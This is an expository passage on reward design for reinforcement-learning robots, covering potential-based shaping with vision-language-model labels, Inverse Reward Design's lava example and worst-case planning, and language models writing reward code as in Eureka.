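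They also show that even a perfect potential can fail to help. In a grid of 25 by 25 squares with $V^*$ as the potential, the best actions earn exactly 0 before the goal and all others earn less. When the starting estimates were 1, every action turned out worse than estimated, so the robot had to keep trying all of them. When they were −1, an action could look good merely because the robot had tried it, so the robot repeated poor ones. Neither version learned the task in 100,000 steps. Starting estimates of 0.01 worked well.

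Adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state doesn't change the order of those potentials, but it adds a fixed amount to the reward for each step. Müller and Kudenko tested several such shifts on the mountain car, with the car's speed as the potential and a reward of −1 per step. Only two settings led to policies that reliably solved the task, and the better one cancelled the −1. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, every shift that increased the reward per step left performance close to zero. The shifts didn't change the best policy for either task, but a robot with limited training time may never find it.

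### Wrong labels and the right goal

Müller and Kudenko's 2026 experiments use a learned order in this way. As in RL-VLM-F, a vision-language model compares pairs of images and a neural network learns scores from the answers. The researchers map each score to a value between 0 and 0.9 and use it as the potential. The potential therefore stays below the goal's reward of 1, so the final step to the goal is still rewarded. RL-VLM-F uses the scores directly as rewards, and for a fair comparison the researchers add the reward for success to those scores.

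The labels came from small vision-language models, with 8 or 16 billion parameters, and were often wrong. The table compares both methods with learning from the success reward alone.

| Simulated task | Correct labels | Scores as potentials | Scores as rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a microwave | 75% | Faster learning | Faster learning |
| Turning on a stove burner | 70% | Faster learning | Interfered with learning |
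| Flipping a light switch | 60% | Faster learning | Interfered with learning |
| Pressing a button | 59% | Faster learning | Interfered with learning |
| Opening a window | 55% | Faster learning | Faster learning |

On two other tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door, the labels were no better than guessing and the potential helped only slightly. The model used for these tasks, and for the button and window tasks, chose the second image at least 80 per cent of the time, regardless of which image was second.

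The button task also shows that a hand-written hint can be worse than a learned one. Meta-World supplies a detailed reward for this task, based on exact positions that the robot wouldn't otherwise have access to. This reward isn't potential-based, and it led to worse policies than the learned potential did.

To measure the effect of wrong labels, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave the right answer a fixed share of the time. They trained the door-opening robot 20 times at each level of accuracy. More accurate labels led to faster learning, but the robot still learned the task when every label was wrong.

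Robots with mostly wrong labels started more slowly than robots without hints, but later overtook them. The researchers suggest that the wrong hints made the robot explore more. Some of the benefit in the other tasks may therefore come from extra exploration rather than from the vision-language model's knowledge. A comparison with random potentials would help separate the two effects.

Nothing in this method requires a vision-language model. The ordered pairs from a run that gets steadily worse could train the same network.

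### A written reward as evidence

Potential-based shaping preserves the written goal, but that goal can be wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass. She tests the reward on both and is satisfied. The robot then encounters lava, which she never thought of, and drives through it because the reward doesn't penalize it.

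Inverse reward design gives a formula for the idea that a written reward is only evidence of the intended one, chosen because it worked in the surroundings the designer had in mind. With $\tilde w$ for the written weights, $w^*$ for the intended ones and $\phi(\xi)$ for the features of a trajectory, the probability of writing $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\langle w^*, \phi(\xi)\rangle\right]\right)$$

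The average is over the trajectories the robot would follow in the designer's test environment if it used $\tilde w$. The constant $\beta$ reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible $w^*$.

An exact calculation would have to consider every reward the designer could have written and plan the robot's behaviour for each. One of the researchers' shortcuts turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning:

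1. The algorithm works out how the robot would behave in the test surroundings with the written reward.
2. It pretends that a person demonstrated this behaviour $\beta$ times.
3. It infers which rewards would explain the demonstrations.

The test environment contained no lava, so the demonstrations provide no information about it. The robot becomes more confident about dirt and grass but remains uncertain about lava.

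The robot also has to take this uncertainty into account when it acts. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and a lava square is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10.

| | Lava is worth −10 | Lava is worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, one on lava | −14 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
| Six steps around it | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

A robot that maximises the average of the plausible rewards crosses the lava, as it would if lava were known to be harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst case among those rewards, so it walks around the lava.

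"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on simulated grids in which 5 per cent of the squares were lava. Robots that used the method entered the lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally. This was true even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier had first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes mistook lava for the target. No people wrote rewards for these experiments, so the results don't show whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the formula assumes. The formula, like the one for demonstrators, also leaves out consistent errors.

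Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. In the table, it would walk around a square worth +10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. A robot in front of the locked door could do the same. If the designer never tested a situation in which the robot could break something, the robot should treat the harm of breaking the door as unknown and ask.

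*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) reduces the designer's work in another way. The designer writes a separate reward for each test environment instead of finding one set of weights that works in all of them. The algorithm treats each reward as independent evidence of the intended reward and combines them to estimate it.

### Language models as reward writers

A language model can also write the reward function as code. An early and influential example is Eureka, from 2023, which gave GPT-4 a simulator's source code and a description of the task. GPT-4 wrote several reward functions, and Eureka trained a policy with each one. It then returned the results to GPT-4, which revised the most successful candidate. Eureka reports that its rewards outperformed those of human experts on most of its simulated tasks.

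This automates much of the trial and error in choosing hints and weights. But the program needs a measure of success to pick the best candidate, so somebody still has to define the goal. It also needs a simulator, because each candidate requires its own training run.

In a 2025 study summarised by Müller and Kudenko, Klissarov and colleagues compared several ways to get rewards from language models. Rewards written as code matched the true goals better than scores based on the similarity between a state and a written goal. However, code can only use quantities that the robot's software provides. A simulator may list a door's angle, but a camera provides only pixels, so somebody has to work out the angle from them before the code can use it. Learning a reward from the language model's preferences worked best in that comparison, although the learned rewards were noisy and sometimes encouraged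 unwanted behaviour.

A language model could also write only the potential, while the designer writes the reward for success. A mistake in the potential might slow the robot's learning, but the best policy would still be the one that is best under the designer's reward alone.
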